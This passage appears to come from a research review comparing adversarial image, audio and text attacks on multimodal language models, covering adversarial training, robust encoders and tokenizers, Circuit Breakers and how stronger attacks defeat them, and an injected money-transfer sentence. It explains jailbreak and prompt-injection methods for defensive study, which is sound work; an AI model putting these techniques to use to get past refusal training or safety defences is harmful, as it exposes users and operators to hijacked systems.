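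A prompt injection usually needs even less information. An assistant that can send email can already write the command, so the attacker only has to convey the action and an address. A sentence such as "forward this conversation to the address below", followed by the address, takes perhaps 20 or 30 tokens, or at most about 500 bits. Plain text can also work better than an image, as it did when Bailey and colleagues told LLaVA that the Eiffel Tower had moved.

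If a model is trained to ignore such instructions, the attacker has to overcome that training as well as state the request. No counting argument gives the number of bits this takes. The agents in *Claudini* overcame such training with 20 optimised tokens, though only to make the model write one word. So a short text seems to hold enough bits for short goals, and bit counts don't explain why the text attacks of 2023 failed.

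The extra control may still help the attacker by making the search easier. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the optimisation for the same 64-token text from different random starting points, they got vectors that pointed in quite different directions, and all reproduced the text perfectly. When there are many solutions, gradient descent only has to reach one. A short suffix has far fewer possible forms, and the ones that work may be so rare that a search seldom finds them. If this is right, Carlini and colleagues' explanation and Fort's partly overlap, because having less to control is one reason it is hard to find text that works.

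The suffix's length may be something that did matter for the email command. A correctly formed command with an address in it could take about 32 tokens by itself, which would leave no space in the suffix to tell the model to write it. An attacker with a web page to fill wouldn't face that limit. Repeating the experiment with a suffix of 100 or 200 tokens would show whether the limit stopped the attack.

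## The view that image encoders are weak because they were not trained to resist attack

CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, was not trained on pictures altered by an attacker. Developers also mostly use text to teach models like LLaVA to refuse harmful requests. So images may be easier to attack simply because developers neglected them. If so, training the encoder to resist attack should close much of the gap with text.

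By contrast, if the attacker's advantage comes only from how many numbers they control, as in Fort's explanation, then a new encoder that takes in the same pixels should help little. Malik and colleagues tested this by fitting LLaVA with encoders trained to resist attack.

### Training on attacked images

The standard training method is adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the current network to find the small change to each picture that raises the loss most. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on those altered pictures, and repeats this with the next batch. As a formula, this is

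$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ a picture, $y$ the correct answer and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. In practice the developer solves the attacker's problem only roughly. Malik and colleagues used three gradient steps per picture, and five worked no better.

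Adversarial training can make a network worse on ordinary pictures. Suppose that photos of cats are on average 2 levels brighter than photos of dogs, on the 0 to 255 scale, in each of tens of thousands of pixel values. An ordinary network can add up these tiny differences and tell the animals apart almost perfectly, but an attacker who may change each value by 8 levels can reverse every one of them. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore brightness and use larger clues, such as the shape of the ears. The network then loses a clue that worked almost perfectly on photos nobody had attacked.

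Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to estimates cited by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step each, and finishing with a short period at 224 × 224 pixels and three steps. This let them train a network of a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web, when the largest earlier adversarially trained network had about 200 million parameters. Web pictures have captions but usually no labels, so they trained the encoder to match each attacked picture to its own caption.

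Wang and colleagues tested the result on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Their largest model classified 71.0% of the photos correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, which was 11.4 points better than the previous best. The model also beat earlier ones by 13 to 14 points on attacks that limit the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, although its training hadn't included such attacks.

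### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

Malik and colleagues built eight versions of LLaVA with the same language model, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but different encoders. They attacked 500 pictures from each of six test sets, using gradients through the whole model to make its captions or answers wrong in any way. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture. LLaVA with the ordinary encoder scores about 100.

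The table shows average scores for four encoders. For two of them, it also shows scores after Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the rest of the model as well. The strong attack uses several correct answers per picture, then runs again on the pictures that survived the first round.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong attack | Questions (% correct), unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strong attack |
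|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Robust, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| Robust, trained on web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary CLIP, rest of model adversarially trained | 54.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 36.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 0 |
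| Robust web encoder, rest of model adversarially trained | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

FARE, an earlier robust encoder, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photos. Its vectors were kept close to the originals so that anyone could put it into an existing model without retraining. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the vectors close limits how robust the encoder can become. The web-trained encoder, which came from the same line of work as Wang and colleagues' models, beat FARE under the strong attack by 28 points on captions and 11.7 points on questions. It is the same size as ordinary CLIP, so size doesn't explain the gain.

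The encoder trained on attacked ImageNet photos alone did poorly even on unaltered pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that an encoder for a language model has to learn from attacked pictures together with text. The ImageNet encoder was also smaller, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

An attacker can still do a lot of damage to the best of these models. With the web-trained encoder, a weaker attack lowers caption scores by 15% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, and question answering by 17% and 37%. A stronger attack at 8/255 lowers caption scores by 57% and question answering by half, so the losses at 4/255 are probably underestimates. With a related robust encoder, the strong attack at 4/255 cut the score on one caption set from 93 to 77.

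Malik and colleagues also tried to make the models produce particular captions, using 25 photos with three target captions each and 10,000 gradient steps. The attack succeeded nearly every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. FARE resisted some attacks at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the web-trained encoder largely stopped the attack at both. This is the best evidence for the view that image encoders are weak because they were not trained to resist attack, although it covers only 75 photo-caption pairs.

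Robust encoders also reduced toxic output. Malik and colleagues ran an image jailbreak like Qi and colleagues', using about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. At 16/255, LLaVA gave 573 toxic replies with ordinary CLIP and 196 with the web-trained encoder that had further adversarial training. At 128/255, the counts were 541 and 261. The attack probably did not cause some of the remaining toxic replies, since over a third of Qi and colleagues' prompts drew toxic text from MiniGPT-4 even with an unaltered picture.

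FARE gave 626 toxic replies at an attack budget of 128/255, more than ordinary CLIP did. The counts are a rough measure, since ordinary CLIP gave fewer toxic replies at 64/255 (503) than at 16/255, even though every picture allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255.

Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA while leaving ordinary CLIP unchanged lowered the model's caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strong attack. This is probably because an attacker can push ordinary CLIP's vectors almost anywhere, so the language model sees many training examples in which the vectors have little to do with the right answer and learns to rely on them less. The same training helped when the encoder was already robust. But when it also updated that encoder, the caption score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

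This could be a problem for models without a separate encoder, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, because developers have no robust encoder to start from. They would probably have to include attacked pictures from early in training.

### Where the damage happens

Malik and colleagues found that the damage passes mainly through the encoder, not the language model. They compared the vectors the language model receives for a picture before and after an attack, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and 0.95 with the robust encoder and further adversarial training.

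Adding an unprotected encoder also undid the protection, because the attacker could work through it. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with a robust encoder alone and with ordinary CLIP added. Adding CLIP raised the average score on two caption sets and a test of reading text in pictures from 67 to 85 on unaltered images, but lowered it from 54 to 13 under attack at 4/255.

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Corrupted but Correct*. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photos as "A coconut." with a budget of 16/255, attacking first the encoder alone and then the whole model. The model wrote about a coconut in 38 cases. In 9 cases, the encoder loss became low but the model's own description didn't mention a coconut. In the other 153, the encoder loss stayed high.

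They then used the logit lens, which converts the vectors at any layer into a ranking of all 152,064 tokens. When the image vectors entered the language model, "coconut" ranked on average 5,724 places higher than normal for the photos where the attack worked, and 3,619 places higher for the resistant ones. By the last layer, it was 3,754 places higher than normal for the first group but 1,580 places lower than normal for the resistant photos. Arokiaraj and colleagues take this to mean that the attack corrupts the encoder about equally for all photos, and that the language model then keeps or suppresses the corruption.

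The evidence for this is weak. Arokiaraj and colleagues defined the resistant photos by their high loss in the attack on the encoder, so the encoder probably did make a difference. Only 9 photos fit the title's description of an internally corrupted image with a correct answer. Arokiaraj and colleagues also report that "coconut" ranks exactly 3,488th for every photo once the model has written "A", with or without an attack. They call this a constant of the architecture, but the ranking should depend on what the photo shows, so a measurement error seems more likely. A success rate of 38 in 200 is low for 16/255, which suggests that a better attack would have got past the language model more often.

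Still, the language model may well matter for some goals. Any corrupted vector can spoil a caption, but getting the model to write an unlikely word also depends on how the language model responds to the vector. Malik and colleagues also gained 4.3 points in question answering under the strong attack by training the language model and the projection on attacked pictures. Other defences, such as Circuit Breakers, also change the language model.

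### A decade of robust classifiers

Image classifiers offer a guide to how far better training could go, because researchers have trained them against attacks for about a decade. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests such classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows how the record has risen.

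| Best model up to | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 entry is from Mądry and colleagues. The 2024 model was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, and it still misclassifies about one photo in four under attack. On RobustBench's 100-class version, the best accuracy under attack is only 42.7%.

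*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model on the ImageNet leaderboard classifies 78.8% of unaltered photos correctly, and 62.1% under attacks at 4/255. Wang and colleagues' 71.0% is higher but is not on the leaderboard. The 62.1% may be slightly too high, because the top model uses a method called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks later lowered the scores of other MeanSparse models on the leaderboard by 2 to 3 points.

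Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary photos. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the test. The gap shrinks with more training data, and the largest web-trained robust encoder that Malik and colleagues tested captioned unaltered pictures as well as ordinary CLIP did.

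Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. The leaderboard counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so an encoder that fails on a quarter of photos might still make the email command very hard to plant. But an attacker who can choose the picture can try many and use one on which the defence fails.

The leaderboard also shows how easily a weak test can make a defence look good. Four of its published defences keep less than 2% accuracy under attack. Carlini and colleagues warned of the same problem with text attacks.

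### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. All the robust encoders in Malik and colleagues' study were trained at 4/255, and doubling the attack budget more than doubled the loss in caption quality. Many attackers, such as jailbreakers, don't have to keep their pixel changes small. The web-trained encoder still reduced toxic replies at 128/255, so some protection extends beyond the training limit, but it isn't reliable against every kind of change.

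Robust encoders can also handle some natural changes to a picture badly. Malik and colleagues compared captions under mild and severe versions of 15 kinds of image damage. Going from mild to severe fog cut the caption score by 14% with ordinary CLIP and by 61% with the robust, web-trained encoder. For low contrast, the drops were 31% and 95%. The robust encoder did better under heavy JPEG compression, where its score fell by 3% and CLIP's by 11%. Developers would have to weigh these losses against the protection against attack, especially for systems that use outdoor cameras.

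### Noise and rephrased questions

A defence that takes less compute is to change the input just before it reaches the model. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture given to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The noise disrupted the attacker's precise tuning of the pixels but barely affected unaltered pictures. The cosine similarity between the vectors for attacked and unaltered pictures rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.71. Scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models.

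The noise also helped against an attacker who knew about it and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the picture. But Malik and colleagues say it doesn't protect against attackers who know everything and adapt fully, and they recommend it only as a practical defence against attackers with less knowledge. For a similar reason, RobustBench generally excludes randomised defences unless they have provable guarantees. Randomness often makes gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

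Defenders can also vary the question. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) have a language model rephrase the user's question in several ways, split each version into simple questions about the picture, and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. They report consistent gains against several attacks with a small loss on unaltered pictures. This should work best when the attacker has tuned a picture to one question, and would probably do little against Bailey and colleagues' images, which also worked on new requests.

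### Guarantees for images and for text

All of these results could change when someone finds a better attack, but a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof. The best-known one for images is randomised smoothing. The defender classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and takes the majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, above one half, then no change with an $L_2$ size smaller than

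$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With strong noise ($\sigma = 0.5$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and a winning label with $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. This is about a tenth of the $L_2$ size of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value in a 224 × 224 image. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each pixel value by less than one level out of 255. More noise would extend the guarantee, but the classifier would then have to recognise images largely hidden by the noise.

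Other certified methods also lose a lot of accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is provably correct under attack on 32.2% of photos at 8/255, but it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered photos correctly. These guarantees also need a fixed list of labels to vote on, whereas a chatbot writes free text. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied smoothing to classification.

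Guarantees against a short text suffix are much simpler. A defence called erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a filter for harmful requests on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches the attacked prompt whenever it would have caught the original request, whatever suffix the attacker chose. A defender could similarly cover each region of a picture in turn to remove a patch, but can't erase a change spread over every pixel.

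Erase-and-check gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt with each shortened version it checks. If the 20 tokens could be scattered anywhere in a 120-token prompt, there would be about $3 \times 10^{22}$ versions to check. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer attacks, such as a whole web page of text. But Zou and colleagues' GCG suffixes and the *Claudini* injections used 20 tokens, so it covers attacks of a realistic size. The smoothing guarantee in the example above falls well short of the 4/255 at which Bailey and colleagues' images began to work.

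## Image and text attacks compared on one model, and what happens when images become tokens

Attacks on LLaVA can't show whether pictures are easier to attack because they are continuous or for some other reason. Meta's Chameleon, an open model from 2024, makes a better test because it turns pictures into tokens. According to *MoMa* (2024), Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and these codes share one vocabulary of 65,536 with the text tokens.

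If images are easy to attack only because the model receives them as continuous numbers, tokenising them should remove the attacker's advantage. Fort's explanation predicts that the advantage shrinks but survives, because the 1,024 tokens hold at most 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, which is about 0.2% of the bits in the raw image but still 42 times the 316 bits in a 20-token text suffix. If images are easy to attack because the encoder wasn't trained to resist attacks, tokenising should change little, since an image tokeniser also starts with an encoder.

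### Rounding to a codebook

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, described vector quantisation, the method behind many image tokenizers. An encoder turns the picture $x$ into vectors $z_e(x)$. The tokenizer compares each vector with every codebook entry $e_j$ and replaces it with the nearest one:

$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2 .$$

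Suppose the codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1, and the encoder's output for one patch is 0.25. The tokenizer rounds this to 0. If the attacker changes the pixels so that the output rises to 0.45, the tokenizer still rounds it to 0, and the language model receives the same input. Just past 0.5, the token changes. The loss is therefore flat except for jumps where a token changes, so its true gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere.

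Developers have the same problem, because they need a gradient to train the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues copied the gradient across the rounding step, as if the step had passed its input through unchanged. An attacker can use the same method, known as a straight-through gradient. In the example, suppose the loss would fall if the token's value rose. The attacker then raises the encoder's output by 0.1 per step. The steps to 0.35 and 0.45 don't change the token, but the next one reaches 0.55 and flips it to 1.

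This works because changes to the pixels accumulate from step to step, even before they change a token. The attacker can send the optimised pixels as they are, and the tokenizer rounds them to tokens. A text attacker who optimises a mixture of tokens has to round it before sending it.

### An earlier attempt to make images discrete

Well before Chameleon, researchers tried to stop image attacks by making the input discrete. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The group, which included Goodfellow, wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that he had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50% to 79%.

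Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke the defence within the year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They ran the real encoding on the forward pass but replaced its step function with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Each gradient was slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. With pixel changes of up to about 8/255, the new attack cut the accuracy of a network that used only the encoding from an apparent 50% to 0%. A network with both the encoding and adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

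Adversarial pictures built on a different network had already cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while attackers with full access to it only got it down to 80%. Full access can't make an attacker weaker, so the gap was a warning that the white-box attack must have been a poor one. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

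A learned codebook is much coarser than thermometer encoding, since it reduces a whole patch to one of a few thousand entries. The 2018 result therefore didn't show whether image tokenizers would be as easy to get around.

### Images against text on Chameleon

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compares image and text attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. Both attacks used the same 80 harmful requests and the same kind of target response, an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The text attack was GCG with 20 tokens and 200 steps. The image attack took 500 gradient steps with no limit on how far the pixels could change.

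To get a gradient, they replaced the rounding step with a small trained network that they call a tokenizer shortcut. They built two versions. The embedding shortcut converts the encoder's vectors directly into vectors for the language model. The one-hot shortcut converts each vector into a mixture of image tokens, then averages those tokens' embeddings. Both shortcuts keep every step from the pixels to the reply continuous.

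The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply. The last column is for a copy of Chameleon with a defence called Circuit Breakers, and the image figures in that column also use the shortcut.

| Attack | Shortcut left in the model | Real tokenizer restored | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
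| Text (GCG) | 63.8 | 63.8 | 10.0 |

The paper's claim that images outperform text is based on the first column, where the best images succeeded on 57 requests and GCG on 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More importantly, Chameleon doesn't contain the shortcut. A running copy of Chameleon tokenises pictures in the normal way, and the images then succeed on 38 requests or on none, while text still succeeds on 51. An attacker who runs their own copy could add the shortcut, but they could also edit the model to stop it refusing. When Rando and colleagues did this by subtracting the refusal-linked direction from the model's internal vectors, the model complied with up to 81.3% of requests.

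The fall to 0% looks like the same rounding problem that made early text relaxations fail. The embedding shortcut can produce vectors that match no codebook entry, and the search could rely on them. Rounding all 1,024 positions with the real tokenizer then removed what the search had found. The one-hot shortcut works with mixtures of real tokens, so rounding did less damage.

Even the 47.5% probably understates what a skilled attacker could achieve. Rando and colleagues used the approximation on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so they were optimising against a slightly different model from the one they tested afterwards. Athalye and colleagues had found in 2018 that this was many times less effective than approximating the backward pass alone, and sometimes didn't work at all. They also suggested that an attack on a classifier should always succeed if there is no limit on the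 changes, and that an attack that doesn't needs improving. The changes to the Chameleon images had no limit, yet the attack still failed on 23 requests with the shortcut in place.

The results also depend heavily on the temperature, which controls how widely each mixture in the one-hot shortcut spreads over the image tokens. With the real tokenizer, Rando and colleagues got 47.5% at a temperature of 6, but 7.8% at 8 and 0% at 1 and 10. They expect there is a lot of room for better methods.

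### What the images cost

Rando and colleagues also report that images need three times less computing than text. They say both attacks take about 100 steps to succeed. A step of the image attack runs 1,024 tokens forward and backward once, and they count a backward run as three forward runs. That gives

$$100 \times 1{,}024 \times (1 + 3) \approx 410{,}000$$

forward-token operations. GCG runs 20 tokens forward for each of 512 candidates and backward once per step:

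$$100 \times 20 \times (512 + 3) = 1{,}030{,}000 .$$

The ratio is about 2.5. The paper's total for GCG is slightly higher, at 1,060,000, because it lists 20,000 backward token operations, although 20 tokens times 100 steps is 2,000. The paper's totals give a ratio of 2.65.

Both counts leave out the tokens that the attacker doesn't control. If the request and the target add 40 tokens, GCG must reprocess them for every candidate, and the image attack needs about a seventh as much computing as GCG. But the default of 512 candidates is wasteful, and Li, Guo and colleagues lost little on Llama-2 by testing only 20. If that held on Chameleon over the same number of steps, the text attack would need about a third as much computing as the image attack. So the difference in computing depends on how well the attacker has tuned GCG, and it is small next to the difference between this attack and the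 2023 ones.

Images had other advantages. A single image optimised over ten requests worked on 72.5% of the 80 test requests with the embedding shortcut, against 50% for a single GCG text. Because Chameleon can also predict image tokens, a defender could apply a perplexity filter to pictures. But the adversarial pictures had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, while GCG's text had higher perplexity than a clean prompt. However, the images hardly worked on other models. The best GCG text raised LLaVA-1.6's rate of harmful replies from 8.8% to 41.3%, and the images raised it only to 10%.

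### Continuous attacks without images

Adjusting a text model's embeddings directly, without images, is another way to measure how much continuity helps an attack, and Ciosek and colleagues did this. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports results for this attack and GCG on the same five models, with 100 harmful prompts each. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | GCG (real tokens) | Gradient descent on embeddings |
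|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2 | 68 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 42 | 90 |
| Phi-3 | 54 | 60 |
| Mistral | 76 | 82 |
| Vicuna | 86 | 94 |

The continuous attack beat GCG on all five models. None of them has an image encoder, so an encoder can't explain the difference. The gap was only 6 to 8 points on three models, but it was large on Llama-3 and Qwen, where GCG did worst. GCG's 2% on Llama-3 may partly reflect a weak run, since it reached 44.5% on Llama-3-8B in the paper that introduced Circuit Breakers. The embedding attack reached 80.4% in the same paper, so the gap was still wide.

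### Circuit Breakers and weak attacks

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) proposes a defence that acts on the language model's internal vectors instead of its input. Fine-tuning makes the vectors in certain layers perpendicular to the original model's on harmful replies, while keeping them close to the originals on ordinary conversations. When the fine-tuned model starts to write something harmful, its vectors diverge from the original model's and the reply breaks down. On Llama-3-8B, this cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and the embedding attack's from 80.4% to 9.6%.

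Rando and colleagues applied the defence to Chameleon using text alone, and it also stopped nearly all the adversarial images. If that result were confirmed, it would count against the view that the weakness lies in the image encoder, because the defence doesn't change the encoder. It would also mean that developers could protect a model against adversarial images without training on any.

But Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon raised the success of the embedding attack to 100% on both of the defended models that Zou, Phan and colleagues had released. They reached between 50% and 60% by changing the optimiser and starting from a readable sentence instead of a row of x's. They reached 100% by also generating 20 replies to each request during the search and counting the attack as a success if any reply was harmful. They note that this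 kind of attack is realistic only for models with public weights.

Attacks limited to real tokens have improved too. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept GCG's search but dropped its fixed opening line as the target. At each step they generated replies from the attacked model, had a judge model score how harmful each one was, and changed the loss to make the more harmful replies more likely. On Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 50%.

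Giving the attacker more tokens helped much less than changing the goal of the search. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) tested ordinary GCG on Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers, using suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, and success stayed between 3% and 7%. Changing the goal had a larger effect even though the longest suffix gave the attacker 24 times as many bits as the shortest, which fits the view of Carlini and colleagues that the low success rates on text come from weak attacks.

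Attacks that edit the model's internals show the same pattern. On Chameleon with Circuit Breakers, removing the refusal direction worked at most 5% of the time. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that removes refusal in several rounds and reached a 75% success rate against Circuit Breakers.

So the 0% to 3.8% success rate for image attacks on the defended Chameleon is weak evidence of protection. Rando and colleagues optimised for a fixed opening line, as the original GCG did, and none of the stronger attacks above were run on Chameleon. The same doubt applies to LLaVA-NeXT. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained its defence on images as well and cut harmful replies by 84% under an image attack at 32/255, but that attack also aimed for a fixed opening.

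### Tokenizers trained to resist attack

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked several tokenizers. They kept the real rounding step in the forward pass and used the straight-through gradient only on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. One system they attacked, FuseLIP, matches pictures with text and receives each picture as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. Another uses the tokenizer UniTok, first for classification and then to supply images to a chat model built on LLaMA-2.

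The original tokenizers gave almost no protection. At 4/255, FuseLIP's average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 0.6%, and UniTok's from 84.1% to 0%. The attack only had to make the answers wrong, and it didn't need a huge number of bits in the tokens to do that, since FuseLIP's 128 tokens hold at most 1,664 bits, about as many as 105 text tokens.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built an attack that needs only the tokenizer. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values, and ignores the codebook and everything after it. At 4/255, this changed about 125 to 127 of FuseLIP's 128 tokens. GCG changes one token per step, while a faint change to the pixels can swap nearly all of a picture's tokens at once. But failed attacks changed almost as many tokens as successful ones, so swapping tokens wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, presumably because many of the new tokens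 meant much the same as the old ones.

To make the tokenizers more resistant to attack, they adversarially fine-tuned the encoder while keeping its vectors close to the original encoder's, much as FARE had done with CLIP. The codebook and the rest of each system stayed fixed. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the original tokenizers and for versions trained against changes of up to 4/255 and 12/255.

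| System | Original, unaltered | Original, attacked at 4/255 | Trained at 4/255, unaltered | Trained at 4/255, attacked at 4/255 | Trained at 12/255, unaltered | Trained at 12/255, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP | 77.3 | 0.6 | 74.6 | 27.0 | 68.1 | 40.0 |
| UniTok, classifying pictures | 84.1 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 36.0 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| UniTok with LLaMA-2, answering questions | 66.9 | 6.4 | 62.5 | 35.2 | 57.5 | 40.0 |

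A smaller version of FuseLIP improved less, from 0.4% to between 20.7% and 36.9%. Accuracy also varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. The UniTok version trained at 12/255 kept 81.4% accuracy on ten easy categories of photo but only 25.6% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The much larger network of Wang, Li and colleagues kept 71% on ImageNet under the same limit. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass over ImageNet, so longer training would probably help.

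A codebook could make this training more effective. A robust continuous encoder shrinks the effect of an attack, but some of it still reaches the language model. A codebook can block it completely, because a vector that moves only a little usually keeps the same nearest entry, and if every vector does, the language model's input doesn't change. After the fine-tuning, the tokenizer-only attack at 4/255 usually changed no tokens in FuseLIP. A stronger attack through the whole system still cut accuracy by at least half in many cases, so an attacker can find image changes that move vectors to a different entry.

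The attack on the chat model is the closest parallel to a prompt injection. In three examples, Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed pictures by up to 4/255 to make the model write a chosen sentence, such as "Please transfer money to this account 123456789". The original model wrote the chosen sentence each time, while the model with the robust tokenizer described the picture instead. The examples show that the attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rate.

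These sentences got through a real codebook, which suggests that Rando and colleagues' images failed on the real Chameleon because of the method used to make them. But the two experiments used different models and had different goals, and Chameleon's safety training may also have made it harder to attack. Repeating the Chameleon experiment with the real tokenizer in the forward pass would separate these causes.

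An image attacker keeps an advantage over a text attacker even when the model turns images into tokens, because the attacker still controls the pixels and every step between the pixels and the codebook is smooth. Text has no such stage before the tokens. A codebook may make the search for an attack less reliable, and it does reduce the number of bits that pass through it, but so far training the encoder has improved robustness more.

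## Attacks on sound waveforms

Sound samples, like pixels, are numbers that an attacker can change in tiny steps. If that is why images are easy to attack, sound should be easy to attack too. But most published success rates for recent audio models are between about 60% and 95%, lower than the 100% that Carlini and colleagues reported for images.

### From samples to spectrogram

A 16-bit recording stores each of its 16,000 samples a second as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Suppose an attacker may move every sample by up to 100 steps either way, about 0.3% of the maximum. Each sample then has 201 possible settings, so one second of sound gives the attacker at most

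$$16{,}000 \times \log_2 201 \approx 122{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

Five seconds of sound give about as many bits as the 224 × 224 image with ε = 8/255, and one second gives about as many as 7,800 tokens of text. As with images, the bound is loose, because many different waveforms produce nearly the same spectrogram. A spectrogram with 128 pitch bands and 100 time steps a second holds only 12,800 numbers per second.

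Gradients can pass through the spectrogram step. Software splits each short window of sound into frequencies, squares the strength of each, adds up the squares within each band and takes the logarithm. These operations are all differentiable, so the chain rule gives a gradient for each sample of the waveform.

The logarithm makes the loss less linear. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a single large step along the gradient, which can be enough to fool an image classifier, could garble a transcription but not produce a chosen one. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Many small steps did produce the chosen transcription, so the curvature prevents targeted attacks that take a single step but not those that use projected gradient descent.

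### Masking and loudness limits

A loud sound makes it harder to hear a quiet one at a similar pitch and time, an effect called masking. An attacker can use this to hide changes beneath speech. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much noise the speech would mask at each moment and pitch, and penalises a change only where it exceeds that amount.

Hiding a change this way also weakens its effect on the model. Suppose speech has an amplitude of 1 in one band, and the attacker adds a sound of amplitude 0.1 in phase with it. The energy rises from 1 to 1.21, so its natural logarithm rises by 0.19. In a nearly silent band with an amplitude of 0.01, the same addition raises the logarithm by 4.8, but a listener would probably hear it.

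Researchers state loudness limits in several ways. Carlini and Wagner use the usual peak measure, which for a change $\delta$ to a recording $x$ is

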